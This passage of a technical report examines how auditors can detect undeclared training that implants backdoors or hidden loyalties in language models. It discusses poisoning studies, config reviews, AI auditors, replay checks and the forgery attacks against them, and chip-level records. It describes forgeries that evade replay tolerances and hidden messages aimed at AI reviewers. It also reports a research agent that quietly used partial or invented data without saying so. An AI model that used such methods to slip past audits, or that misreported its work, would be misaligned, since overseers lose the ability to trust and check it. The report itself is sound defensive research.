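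Those 250 documents made up 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016%, of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If all the documents were equally long, a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 1.6% chance of containing a poisoned one. Even if the attacker had added the documents to the run instead of replacing other text with them, the extra training would have taken a single chip working at Meta's speed only 82 seconds.

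Souly and colleagues got similar results for two other behaviours. They taught a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. For the Llama model, the attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

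These results don't show that 250 documents could give a model a secret loyalty. All three behaviours depend on a fixed trigger and are easy to describe. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may need more data, such as an AI agent taking malicious actions in particular situations. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that developers normally do afterwards. When they continued to train the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so assuming that the number of documents needed stays the same for a model 30 times as large is an extrapolation.

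Lamerton and Roger trained both a fixed-trigger backdoor and a narrow loyalty into their 7-billion-parameter model by the same method. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took the full set of conversations, at least 60 times as many. A loyalty that guided a model's behaviour across many situations might take much more data, although nobody knows how much.

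Lamerton and Roger also found that the loyalty survived when poisoned conversations made up only 3.125% of the data. They lowered the share by adding ordinary chat, while keeping the amount of poisoned data about the same, at roughly 48,000 exposures. The result agrees with Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but it doesn't show that a few hundred would be enough to implant a loyalty.

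Forty-eight thousand conversations are much harder to slip into a dataset unnoticed than 250 documents, but if they replace other text, they add no more to the compute total than the 250 documents would. To detect the substitution, the auditor has to compare the hashes of the files the job read with those of the declared dataset. If the poisoned conversations were already in the dataset when the developer declared it, the hashes will match, and the auditor will have to read the data.

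## What can a review of training code and configuration reveal?

The code and configuration of a training job determine which weights it starts from, which data it reads and which behaviour it rewards. An auditor who compares them with the declaration can find an undeclared dataset or training stage even if it used almost no compute. In the running example, the auditor has traced checkpoint X to a cloud account and knows how long its chips were busy, but needs the job's code and configuration to learn what the chips computed. The comparison fails if the auditor doesn't have the code that actually ran, or if someone has put the same false information in both the declaration and the configuration.

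### From the launch command to the released model

An auditor can read the training code in the order a job uses it, from the command that starts the job to the file that reaches customers, and compare the code at each point with a declared document.

| Part of the pipeline | Possible sign of undeclared training | Document to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Job launcher (the script that submits jobs to the cluster) | A command for a training job that the declaration omits | List of declared runs |
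| Configuration files and overrides | A final setting that differs from the declared one | Declared settings for the run |
| Dataset registry and mixture weights | An unlisted dataset, or a different share for a listed one | Declared data mixture |
| Stage schedule | An extra phase, or a change of data partway through | Declared list of stages |
| Reward functions and graders | An extra term in the score, or an unlisted grading model | Declared reward specification |
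| Checkpoint loading | A starting file that no declared stage produced | Declared checkpoint lineage |
| Weight merging | An ingredient with no training run behind it | Declared merge recipe |
| Export to release | An adapter or converted file that doesn't come from the approved checkpoint | Release approval |

Engineers usually assemble a job's configuration in layers. They start with a base file of common settings, add smaller files for a particular model or stage, and type last-minute changes into the launch command. If two layers give different values for the same setting, the later one normally overrides the earlier one. An auditor who reads only the base file may therefore see settings that no job ever used. The auditor needs the resolved configuration, which is the list of settings the software produces by combining all the layers.

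A dataset registry links each short dataset name in the configuration to its data files. As with checkpoints, the auditor should compare hashes as well as names. The auditor also has to read the code for the filters that remove unwanted text before training. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could replace a filter with a less accurate one. They suggest planting known malicious samples and checking that the filters catch them. They also recommend keeping the filters' workings secret and dividing the work among separate teams, so that no insider knows how to get past all of them. The developer would have to make an exception to this secrecy for the auditor.

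In reinforcement learning, a loyalty could enter the model without any extra dataset. The reward for a reply is often a weighted sum of several scores, for example:

reward = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × tone

An undeclared third term in the reward would be easy to see in the code, but a biased grader would be harder to notice, because it could reward biased replies while the reward code stayed exactly as declared. If the grader is a language model, the auditor therefore has to read the grader's instructions and trace its training history. The auditor may also find honest mistakes, such as code that grades reasoning the developer meant to leave ungraded.

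Merging and export are easier to check because the auditor can repeat both steps from the declared checkpoints using little compute and compare the results with the merged model and the released file.

### When the tokens don't add up

Suppose the auditor examines job 117, the supervised fine-tuning run that produced checkpoint S. The configuration below and its accompanying figures are invented.

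```
Base file in the repository
  steps: 2000
  sequences_per_step: 256
  tokens_per_sequence: 4096
  mixture: chat_v3 0.60, code_v2 0.25, safety_v1 0.15

Override in the launch command
  mixture: chat_v3 0.60, code_v2 0.25, safety_v1 0.11, misc_v1 0.04
```

A sequence is a block of text of fixed length. The job consumed:

2,000 × 256 × 4,096 = 2,097,152,000 tokens

The developer's declaration lists three datasets and the number of tokens from each used in training. The auditor compares these numbers with the ones the base file implies and with the data loader's count.

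| Dataset | Implied by the base file | Declared | Counted by the data loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat_v3 | 1,258 million | 1,258 million | 1,258 million |
| code_v2 | 524 million | 524 million | 524 million |
| safety_v1 | 315 million | 231 million | 231 million |
| misc_v1 | None | None | 84 million |
| Total | 2,097 million | 2,013 million | 2,097 million |

The declared mixture omits 84 million of the tokens the job consumed, or 4%. If the loader counted tokens separately for each dataset, the auditor can see that the missing tokens came from misc_v1. If only the total survives, the auditor knows that undeclared text went into the model and can ask for it. The gap is larger than the 69 million tokens estimated earlier for Lamerton and Roger's training conversations. Because misc_v1 replaced safety data, the gap would not show up in compute records.

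A crash could produce the same gap. A run that ended at step 1,920 after a restart had made it repeat 80 steps would also have processed 2,097 million tokens, 84 million of them for the second time. The auditor can rule this out if the final checkpoint has step number 2,000 and the log shows no restart. Padding, the blank tokens that fill up short sequences, could also explain the gap, because a job's total may include it while the count for each dataset does not. The auditor can measure the padding by running the declared data through the same loader.

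The loader picks sequences at random in the proportions the mixture sets, so small departures from those proportions are normal. The job used 512,000 sequences. With a share of 15%, safety_v1 should have supplied 76,800 of them, with a standard deviation of:

√(512,000 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 256 sequences

It supplied 56,320. A shortfall of 80 standard deviations is too large to plausibly be chance, so the job can't have used the mixture in the repository. The auditor could have worked this out from the declared figure for safety_v1 alone, without knowing that misc_v1 existed.

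This kind of reconciliation needs exact counts. For Llama 3.1, a token count rounded to the nearest tenth of a trillion could be off by 50 billion tokens, 5,000 times as many as in the small hidden fine-tuning run considered earlier.

### The code in the repository and the code that ran

The repository contains the code that engineers chose to save, but a job may have run something different. Engineers often edit a file, start a job to test the change, and save the edit later or not at all. A job can also download code when it starts or take settings from the machine it runs on. Most of these differences come from ordinary working habits, although ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for tampering with model training.

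A commit hash identifies the exact contents of a repository at one saved version. If the launcher stores this hash with every job, an auditor can retrieve those files years later. The hash doesn't cover edits that were uncommitted when the job started, but the launcher can block such jobs or keep a copy of the edits.

A container digest is a hash that identifies the exact software image a job started from. Engineers often refer to an image by a tag such as "latest" instead, and they can move that tag to a newer image at any time. A record that contains only the tag therefore doesn't show which software the job used. Even the digest doesn't cover files that the job downloads or reads from shared storage after it starts.

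Settings captured at run time record some of what the two hashes leave out. They should include the resolved configuration, the full launch command, the versions of all loaded packages, and any environment variables (settings that a program takes from the machine it runs on). For job 117, the commit hash would lead the auditor to the base file, which gives safety_v1 a 15% share, and the captured settings would show the override that added misc_v1.

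The launcher should record the job's settings from outside the job, because altered code inside the job could write a false record. The auditor should also read the launcher's code, in case someone has changed it.

Training code also depends on packages written by outsiders, which depend on further packages. A lock file lists the exact version of each one, often with its hash, so an auditor can check whether a job used the published version. But many packages contain compiled code, which is hard to read. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file, so the auditor can compile the package and compare hashes. If the build isn't reproducible, the auditor can read the source code but has to trust that the compiled code came from it.

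### How often reviewers find a mismatch

Researchers have measured how well AI models check code against the paper that describes it, which closely resembles checking code against a declaration. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 635 mismatches from 276 papers and their codebases. Of these, 92 were real mismatches that users or researchers had reported, and GPT-5 had planted the other 543. The two best of the 22 models tested found 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7%).

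The models missed far more mismatches than they falsely reported. In a check of 20 papers, 88% of GPT-5's reports and 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were correct, but GPT-5 found only 51% of the known mismatches and Gemini 2.5 Pro found only 41%.

The models were best at detecting when the code lacked a step described in the paper. They had the most trouble detecting when the code contained an important step that the paper left out, as with an undeclared training stage. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest that a model can use the paper as a list of things to look for in the code, whereas code contains many details that a paper doesn't need to mention.

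Checking the paper against the code and the code against the paper helps find mismatches. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had some AI agents look in the code for each claim in the paper, while others picked out important parts of the code and looked for them in the paper. On the same 92 real mismatches, GPT-5.4 found 58.7% alone and 80.4% as part of this system. Across four models, the system improved detection most for steps missing from the paper, by an average of 28.5 percentage points. A simpler division of the work among agents found 75.0% of the mismatches, but about a quarter of its reports were wrong. Adding rules for discarding trivial findings and resolving misunderstandings between agents reduced that share to about 6%.

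*SciCoQA* leaves out ordinary bugs, as well as differences that a user could fix by changing a configuration file, so the override in job 117 might not have counted as a mismatch. This exclusion matters less for settings, because an ordinary program can compare two lists of them without a language model.

AI auditors also do better with logs and code than with a written account alone. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, using machine-learning projects carried out by two automated research systems. They looked for four kinds of fault, including training on data meant for the final test. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault, and planted it by hand where it was too rare. Their auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and newer models may well do better.

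| What the auditor received | Faulty projects it caught | Sound projects it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor did little better than guessing with the paper alone, but with all three, its detection rate might be good enough for checking a short list of suspicious jobs. The list in the previous section had 150 jobs that had read the model's weights and saved a model file. At these rates, the auditor would have a 78% chance of flagging the hidden job and would also flag about 45 innocent ones. People could then examine the flagged jobs. Across all 4 million jobs from Meta's research clusters, the same false-alarm rate would flag 1.2 million innocent jobs.

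An auditor who has no declaration to compare with the code will probably find much less. In *PROBE* (2026), ten models searched whole repositories for bugs, and the best model found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. A panel of AI judges rated most of the models' other findings as real bugs, but these tended to be local faults such as wrong arithmetic. The bugs that maintainers had fixed more often involved incomplete handling of inputs, or errors in the parts of the software that other programs use.

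Reading the declaration without the code is also unlikely to reveal a missing stage. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions.

None of these experiments tested an auditor against an insider who knew how the audit worked and had time to prepare. Their detection rates therefore probably overstate how often an auditor would find a training stage that someone had deliberately hidden.

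### Millions of jobs and AI readers

We found no public figures for how much training code a frontier developer has or how many configurations it runs. Meta's 4 million research jobs give some idea of the scale. At ten minutes per job, reading all their configurations would take one person more than 300 years of full-time work. Reading those of the 150 jobs on the short list would take 25 hours. Many jobs share the same code and differ in only a few settings, so software can group them and show the auditor only the differences.

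The amount of code is a separate problem. In *SciCoQA*, the models found fewer mismatches as the input grew longer, even though half the codebases had fewer than about 39,000 tokens. A frontier developer's training code is presumably much larger, so an AI auditor would have to read it in parts and might miss a fault that depends on how several parts work together.

AI models will probably do much of this reading, partly because human reviewers often don't look at code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of published papers. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the code, and one said a human reviewer wouldn't have. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI agents found code that ran without errors but computed the wrong quantity. Human reviewers hadn't raised these faults. One analysis, for example, used simulated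 data where it should have used real data.

But people may stop checking what the AI reports. Some of the scientists who assessed the AI-written reviews checked claims about code by asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and one said they hadn't gone through the code by hand. If an audit works like this, a person may sign a conclusion that only AI models have examined. The auditor can reduce this risk by requiring the AI to cite the file and line behind each finding and having a person read those lines.

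The results also depend heavily on how the auditor words the task. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had an OpenAI model read 231 pieces of scientific code eight times each. Each piece carried out one step of a larger research problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the model flagged 87.7% of the defective pieces and 68.7% of the correct ones at least once. These figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0% when the instructions named the step the code was meant to carry out. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Claude Code found 73.3% of 180 errors planted in machine-learning papers with structured instructions and 34.4% with free-form ones. An audit report should therefore include the exact instructions and the false-alarm rate.

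It also matters which company's model reads the code. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other AI agents. If a Claude model then audited that code, a blind spot or hidden loyalty shared by both models could affect both the code and the audit. In Dong's experiment, the model that had written the code had a detection rate for defective pieces 46.9 percentage points lower than the OpenAI model's. It also flagged fewer correct pieces, so some of the difference may come from a tendency to flag less code overall. An outside auditor would still be wise to use a model from another company.

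People who know an AI will read their files can also try to influence it. Luo and colleagues cite a report that researchers hid messages in papers to get better reviews from AI systems. Code and logs could contain such messages too, so an AI auditor needs safeguards against following instructions in the material it reads.

AI research agents can also introduce undeclared data without anyone intending it. Luo and colleagues provided scripts for loading the full datasets to one automated research system, but in five of 20 runs the system used only part of the data or made up its own. Its final papers sometimes didn't mention this. If agents like this prepare training runs at a frontier developer, the developer's staff may not know about every dataset that belongs in the declaration.

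Ordinary programs, rather than AI models, should do some checks. Dong also planted faults in small data tables of 120 rows each. The OpenAI model missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 with one shuffled column. A program can add up the tokens from each dataset in job 117 far more reliably, and an AI model or a person can then investigate the gap.

### When every record agrees

Comparing the declaration, configuration and logs will not reveal a false figure that appears in all three. Dong tested this with 74 small sets of files, each containing a program, its log, a results file and a report. In 49 sets the files disagreed with one another, and in the other 25 they agreed on a wrong result. A checker that traced every reported number back to its source caught all 49 disagreements but none of the 25 consistent errors.

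The OpenAI model caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the correct result from the code. It also flagged 12 of the 74 sets that Dong had meant to be free of faults, and in eight of those 12 it had found a real mistake Dong had made in preparing the files.

The model could do this because the calculations were small. Nobody can read a training job's code and data and work out which weights it should produce. If every record of job 117 had agreed on the same three datasets, the auditor would have had to rerun part of the job to find out whether those datasets could have produced S.

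## Can an auditor re-run part of the training to check it?

An auditor who has the right checkpoints can re-run short stretches of a declared training job and check whether they produce the recorded weights. This method, called replay, can expose a false account even when the declaration, configuration and logs all agree. Repeating a whole pretraining run would cost too much, so the auditor repeats a random sample. The sample will probably catch a falsehood that covers much of the training but miss one confined to a short stretch.

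### How a replay works

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the basic method, and later work has added safeguards. For job 117, the fine-tuning job of 2,000 steps from the running example, a replay could go as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint, including the optimiser's state, every 50 steps, which divides the job into 40 segments. The developer also records the settings, the random seeds and the order of the training examples.
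2. The developer gives the auditor a single hash that covers all these records, such as the root of a Merkle tree.
3. The auditor then draws some segments at random, say five of the 40.
4. The developer hands over the records for those five segments, and the auditor checks them against the hash.
5. The auditor loads the checkpoint at the start of each segment, trains for 50 steps on the declared data in the recorded order, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the segment's end.

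The draw has to come after the commitment. A developer who knew which segments the auditor would choose could falsify the others without risk.

The auditor needs a measure of how well the weights match. *SciCheck* uses a ratio of two distances:

e = ‖ŵ − w₁‖ ÷ ‖ŵ − w₀‖

Here w₀ and w₁ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and ŵ is the result of the replay. An exact match gives e = 0. A value of 1 means that w₁ differs from ŵ by as much as the whole segment moved the weights. The auditor accepts the segment if e is below a tolerance chosen beforehand.

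The launch command for job 117 replaced some of the safety data with an undeclared dataset, which supplied about 10 of the 256 sequences in each step. An auditor who replayed any of the job's five segments with the three declared datasets would therefore train on partly different text, and could detect the substitution if its effect on the weights exceeded the tolerance.

This job is small enough that the auditor may be able to repeat all 2,000 steps instead of sampling them. If the model were as large as Llama 3.1 405B, that would take about 3,500 GPU-hours at Meta's pretraining speed, or roughly 0.01% of the GPU-hours used for pretraining. Storage would be a bigger burden, because the checkpoints would fill about 200 terabytes.

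### Why the same training gives different weights

Computers round most sums, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

Each training step involves a vast number of additions, split across the chips. Because of rounding, the order of the additions can change the total. That order depends on the number of chips, how the software splits the model across them, and sometimes which part of a chip finishes first. Even with a fixed order, totals may differ because chips from different makers round low-precision intermediate results differently, as Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CertiSum*. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*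 (2026) reports that three NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100, computed different scores for the next token from the same model.

These differences are tiny at first, but they grow because each training step builds on the one before. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They repeated its training with the same code, data order and initial weights, and divided the distance between the two results by the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated one step at a time, the ratio was about 0.001. When they repeated the entire run of 78,000 steps, it was 0.955, so the second model was almost as far from the first as an independently trained model would be. An auditor who can't reproduce the arithmetic exactly therefore has to replay short segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint.

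The tolerance has to be wider than the error an honest replay would show. In *SciCheck*, the verifier replays parts of a training run of their own and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error they see. For one kind of image classifier, this gave values from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the run. At 0.84, a recorded checkpoint could be wrong by 84% of how far the weights moved over the whole segment and still pass. In a run with a tolerance of 0.65, one segment passed with an error of 0.58, although the developer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

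### Attacks on Proof-of-Learning

Jia and colleagues were mainly concerned with ownership disputes. If a thief steals a model and claims to have trained it, the real owner can produce the intermediate checkpoints, which the thief would have to forge. Jia and colleagues argued that a convincing forgery would take at least as much work as training the model. To save effort, their verifier replayed only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, where they expected forgeries to show.

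Other researchers soon described forgeries that took less computation. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that those forgeries worked only against weak settings of the check, but built others that worked against a range of settings with a fraction of the computation. Broadly, their forgeries exploited the check's tolerance and its predictable choice of segments. All seven researchers who wrote the original paper also co-wrote this critique.

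If the auditor picks segments at random after the commitment, the developer can't predict which ones will be checked. It is harder to decide how much noise to allow between the original run and the re-run, because the tolerance must pass honest segments and still reject forged ones. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove a replay check secure without a better understanding of how this noise affects training.

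A process audit also faces a stronger opponent than an ownership dispute does. A model thief wants to avoid the cost of training, whereas a developer hiding a training stage has a large cluster and may be willing to spend a lot on a false record. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore sought a stricter check that would hold against anyone with a feasible amount of computing power, although they acknowledge that their methods don't provably achieve this.

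### Checking which data the model saw

One of their methods ties the order of the training data to its content. The developer hashes every training example, combines the hashes with a number of its choice, and hashes the result again:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, r is the developer's number, and s is the random seed that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one example gives a completely different order, so it is very hard to train a model on one dataset and then construct another that seems to explain the same checkpoints.

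Another method relies on the fact that, for a short time after training on a text, a model predicts it better than new text. The auditor measures this advantage at several checkpoints for a sample of the declared examples. It should be largest at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on the example. If there is no peak there, the model probably didn't train on that data at that point.

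Choi and colleagues tested these ideas on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. With 1% of the examples and without any replay, the checks took 1.3% as much compute as the training. In simulations, they detected a record spliced from two runs and another with checkpoints that no training had produced. They also identified segments in which training had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

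Extra data matters most when checking for a hidden loyalty, but it is harder to detect because the auditor can't test the model's memory of examples nobody has disclosed. When the researchers added 5% of undeclared computer code to one segment, replay exposed the addition because the replayed weights differed measurably from the recorded ones. But the auditor has to choose the right segment to replay. A large addition may cause an unusually big change in the weights, which would help the auditor find it. Choi and colleagues say their methods would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments and can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

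Their approach also excludes reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during training, so nobody can fix the data's order in advance. An auditor could still replay the weight updates using replies the developer saved, but would need a separate check that the model generated those replies.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a share f of the segments is false and the auditor draws k of them at random. The chance of drawing at least one false segment is:

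P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of segments that are false | Segments checked | Chance of drawing a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 95% |

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the run. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks are enough whether the run has 10,000 segments or a million. Sampling is therefore an efficient way to catch a developer who skipped much of the training or used the wrong data throughout.

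Checking randomly chosen segments is an inefficient way to find a single false one, because the chance of drawing it equals the share of segments the auditor checks. The main pretraining stage of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model would divide into 1,414 segments of up to 1,000 steps. Fifty checks would have a 3.5% chance of including the false segment. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to replay 1,344 segments, nearly the whole run. Replaying the false segment would still miss its error if the error fell within the tolerance.

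The auditor can do better by first comparing the hashes where each segment joins the next and where the last one joins the released model. *SciCheck* doesn't yet include this check, so a developer could commit segments from one run and submit a model from another, as the paper acknowledges.

If every join holds, any undeclared training that contributed to the model must lie inside a declared segment. The auditor can then concentrate on the stages that take little compute to replay in full. Replaying all of DeepSeek-V3's declared post-training, for example, would add about 0.2% to the cost of the model. Recent reinforcement learning can use a much larger share of the compute, so replaying it would take more. The auditor would still have to sample pretraining, and the sample could easily miss a small amount of poisoned data.

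### SciCheck and AFTUNE

*SciCheck* combines replay with a statistical test. The verifier trains a reference model using the same procedure, records statistics about each weight update, and looks for runs whose statistics seem abnormal. The verifier also replays ten randomly chosen 50-step segments. The experiments used three small networks of about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, two for classification and one for compressing images. Some runs were honest, while others had altered weight updates, corrupted training data or steps that nobody had computed.

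The combined system had F1 scores of 0.906 to 0.976, where 1 means catching all cheating with no false alarms. It rejected no honest runs for two of the networks and 4.4% of them for the third. Most of the detection came from replay. The statistical detectors barely distinguished fabricated runs from honest ones, because a developer can submit statistics copied from real training.

Replay caught every run with corrupted data, even when only 10% of the examples were affected, because the corruption was spread through the whole run. It did worse when the developer had fabricated one continuous part:

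| Share of the run fabricated | Fabricated runs accepted |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31–47% |
| 30% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0% |

These results roughly match the sampling formula, which predicts that ten checks would miss a 10% fabrication 35% of the time. If someone had tampered with only one segment, the chance of drawing it would have been between 1.5% and 12%.

Checking a submission took at most 1.5 seconds of replay, but verification as a whole took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because of the reference run. No auditor could do that much computation for a frontier model. Since the statistical test added so little, an auditor could reasonably drop the reference run and set the tolerance from a few replayed segments instead.

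AFTUNE, which Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, works with much larger models. It is for a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model but isn't allowed to see the weights. The system divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. During training, the company saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer. Later, the customer picks some blocks, and a protected area of a processor at the cloud company recomputes them and reports whether the results match the company's records. The blocks are small enough for the check to fit in the protected area's limited memory.

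Jin and colleagues found that recording the evidence slowed the training of Qwen3-14B by 11% to 28% and of Llama-3.1-8B by 18% to 36%, with larger blocks causing less slowdown. With medium-sized blocks, the Llama run required 146 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples, so half a million examples would require about 36 terabytes. Recomputing one such block took 48 seconds.

The detection rates below are for the same model and block size. They come from a sampling formula, not from a test with simulated cheating.

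| What the cloud company did | Blocks checked | Calculated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Poisoned 10% of the training data | 20% | 35.9% |
| Altered 10% of the weights at one point in training | 50% | 50.0% |

In the last row, the alteration affects only one block, so the chance of finding it equals the share of blocks checked. For poisoned data, the customer can improve the odds by checking only the blocks where data enters the model. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 10% of those blocks would give a 90% chance of exposing an attack with 1,401 poisoned examples.

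An auditor of a frontier developer can't apply all of AFTUNE's method directly. In AFTUNE, the customer supplies the training data, so any departure from it is suspicious. But in a process audit, the developer supplies the data and might have poisoned it beforehand.

The experiments give some reason for optimism about tolerance. When Jin and colleagues tried to implant backdoors by altering the weights directly, they had to make changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors in a replay. This evidence covers only the attacks they tried, so it doesn't supply the general proof that Fang and colleagues found missing.

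### Making the replay exact

The tolerance problem disappears if a replay gives the same weights down to the last bit. The auditor can then compare hashes, and even a small change to the training data would almost certainly change the hash.

In 2021 this was not achievable even for small models. Jia and colleagues repeated the full run of ResNet-20 with the deterministic options switched on in PyTorch, a widely used training library, and the ratio fell from 0.955 to 0.569. The options also slowed training and reduced the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point.

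By 2026, deterministic training had become increasingly standard in industry, according to *DASH* (2026). *DASH* reports that deterministic mode can still reduce training throughput by up to 37.9%, and recovers part of this loss by rescheduling some of the additions. DeepSeek-V4 was trained with software that is deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a similar result for reinforcement learning and calls exact reproducibility "a *tractable engineering problem*".

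An auditor with different chips cannot repeat a training run exactly, even if the developer can on its own cluster. One solution, proposed in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), is for the developer to train at higher precision than it needs, round the results, and log which way it rounded values near a rounding boundary. The auditor then rounds those values the same way, so small differences between chips don't build up.

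Rhyner and colleagues avoid the rounding instead. If every sum is exact, the order of the additions doesn't matter. They use a 4-bit number format, whose products need so few bits that a chip's ordinary 32-bit running total can usually hold the sum exactly. Their software checks for this and recomputes any other sums with a slower, exact method. In a test of 200 training steps on an 8-billion-parameter model, AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical weights. On three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the method made each step 12% to 61% slower at the larger input sizes. According to their paper, an earlier system for exact replay on different hardware took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training.

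Exact replay doesn't change the auditor's odds in the sampling table or settle who should run the replay. Choi and colleagues point out that a verifier might not be able to get the same hardware as the developer. If the suspect is one engineer, the company's other staff can replay the segments on its own cluster. If the suspects are the company's leaders, the auditor needs control of the machines or a protection like AFTUNE's. Otherwise, staff could return the expected checkpoint without doing the training.

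### Proofs without a replay

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace both the sample and the auditor's access to confidential material. The developer commits to the training data and the final weights, then produces a file that proves the declared procedure produces those weights from that data. The proof covers every step, so no segment goes unchecked, and a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing. The auditor learns nothing about the data or the weights except that the claim is true, and checking the file takes far less work than repeating the training.

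The difficulty is the time it takes to produce the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving a job with 2,000 steps would take three weeks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reduces the work by training only an adapter. Proving one step took 17 seconds for a smaller adapter and 31 seconds for a larger one, so 10,000 steps would take between two and four days. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second.

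Liang and colleagues' method proves how well a committed model scores on text that the auditor chooses afterwards. It does not cover training, and they consider a proof of every training step impractical for large language models with current techniques. Their 13-billion-parameter model is the largest in this group of studies, and they report a proving time of 131 seconds for its main operations.

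Such a proof could still be useful if the developer won't release the weights, because it guarantees that the test used the committed model. It doesn't make the test better at finding a loyalty. The model can score very well if the auditor's text never includes the condition that activates the loyalty.

### What a matching replay leaves open

A replay can verify training only up to the last committed checkpoint. If an engineer fine-tunes the model after that, all the earlier segments will still match. The auditor therefore has to compare the last checkpoint with the model that customers use, including any adapter loaded with it, and repeat the comparison whenever the developer updates the model.

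The auditor should also check the weights that training started from. If the developer claims they were random, a statistical test can show whether they follow the declared distribution. Jia and colleagues found that such a test could detect training after an average of seven steps in ResNet-20 and after a single step in the larger ResNet-50. If the developer started from another company's model, the auditor also needs that model's training record, and so on back to random weights. Without these records, the auditor can replay only the training done after the developer obtained the model.

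A more basic limit is that a matching re-run doesn't show that the declared data was harmless. Suppose the declaration for job 117 had included the extra dataset, and that some of its conversations taught the model to favour a principal. Every segment would have matched, because an exact replay would reproduce that loyalty along with everything else the model had learned. The same is true of a biased grader in reinforcement learning, or of poisoned documents that someone slipped into the pretraining data before the developer hashed it.

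## Can the chips keep a record that the developer cannot rewrite?

An auditor who suspects a company's leaders can rely on few records, because the leaders may control most of them, along with the machines needed for a replay. The chips that do the training could provide more independent evidence, since they can sign records with secret keys that their owner can't easily extract. Some of NVIDIA's recent chips already do this to show which software started on them. But no manufacturer appears to sell a chip that logs all the training it does, which is the record an auditor would most want when looking for an undeclared training stage.

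### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit proposes that chips should occasionally save the weights they are working on, so that inspectors can later demand an explanation for them.

On each chip, new firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) interrupts the work at random moments, copies the weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage, and computes their hash. The timing is random because a developer who could predict a snapshot could swap in false weights just before it. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only a piece of it. The chip either stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspectors trust. To keep the owner from replacing the firmware, the chip would run only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

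For each snapshot, the developer has to produce a training transcript that leads to the snapshot's weights, and inspectors replay parts of it on a cluster that both sides trust. A snapshot contains millions or billions of values, so nobody could match one by guesswork. A developer might still forge a transcript, as with any check that relies on replay.

Inspectors also need a directory of every chip and its owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so a group of governments could count the chips at the factory and record each later sale. Inspectors would pick chips at random from this directory, confirm their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. Shavit considers physical inspection necessary because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its signatures. Most such attacks leave damage that an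 inspector could find.

The number of chips to inspect in each period is:

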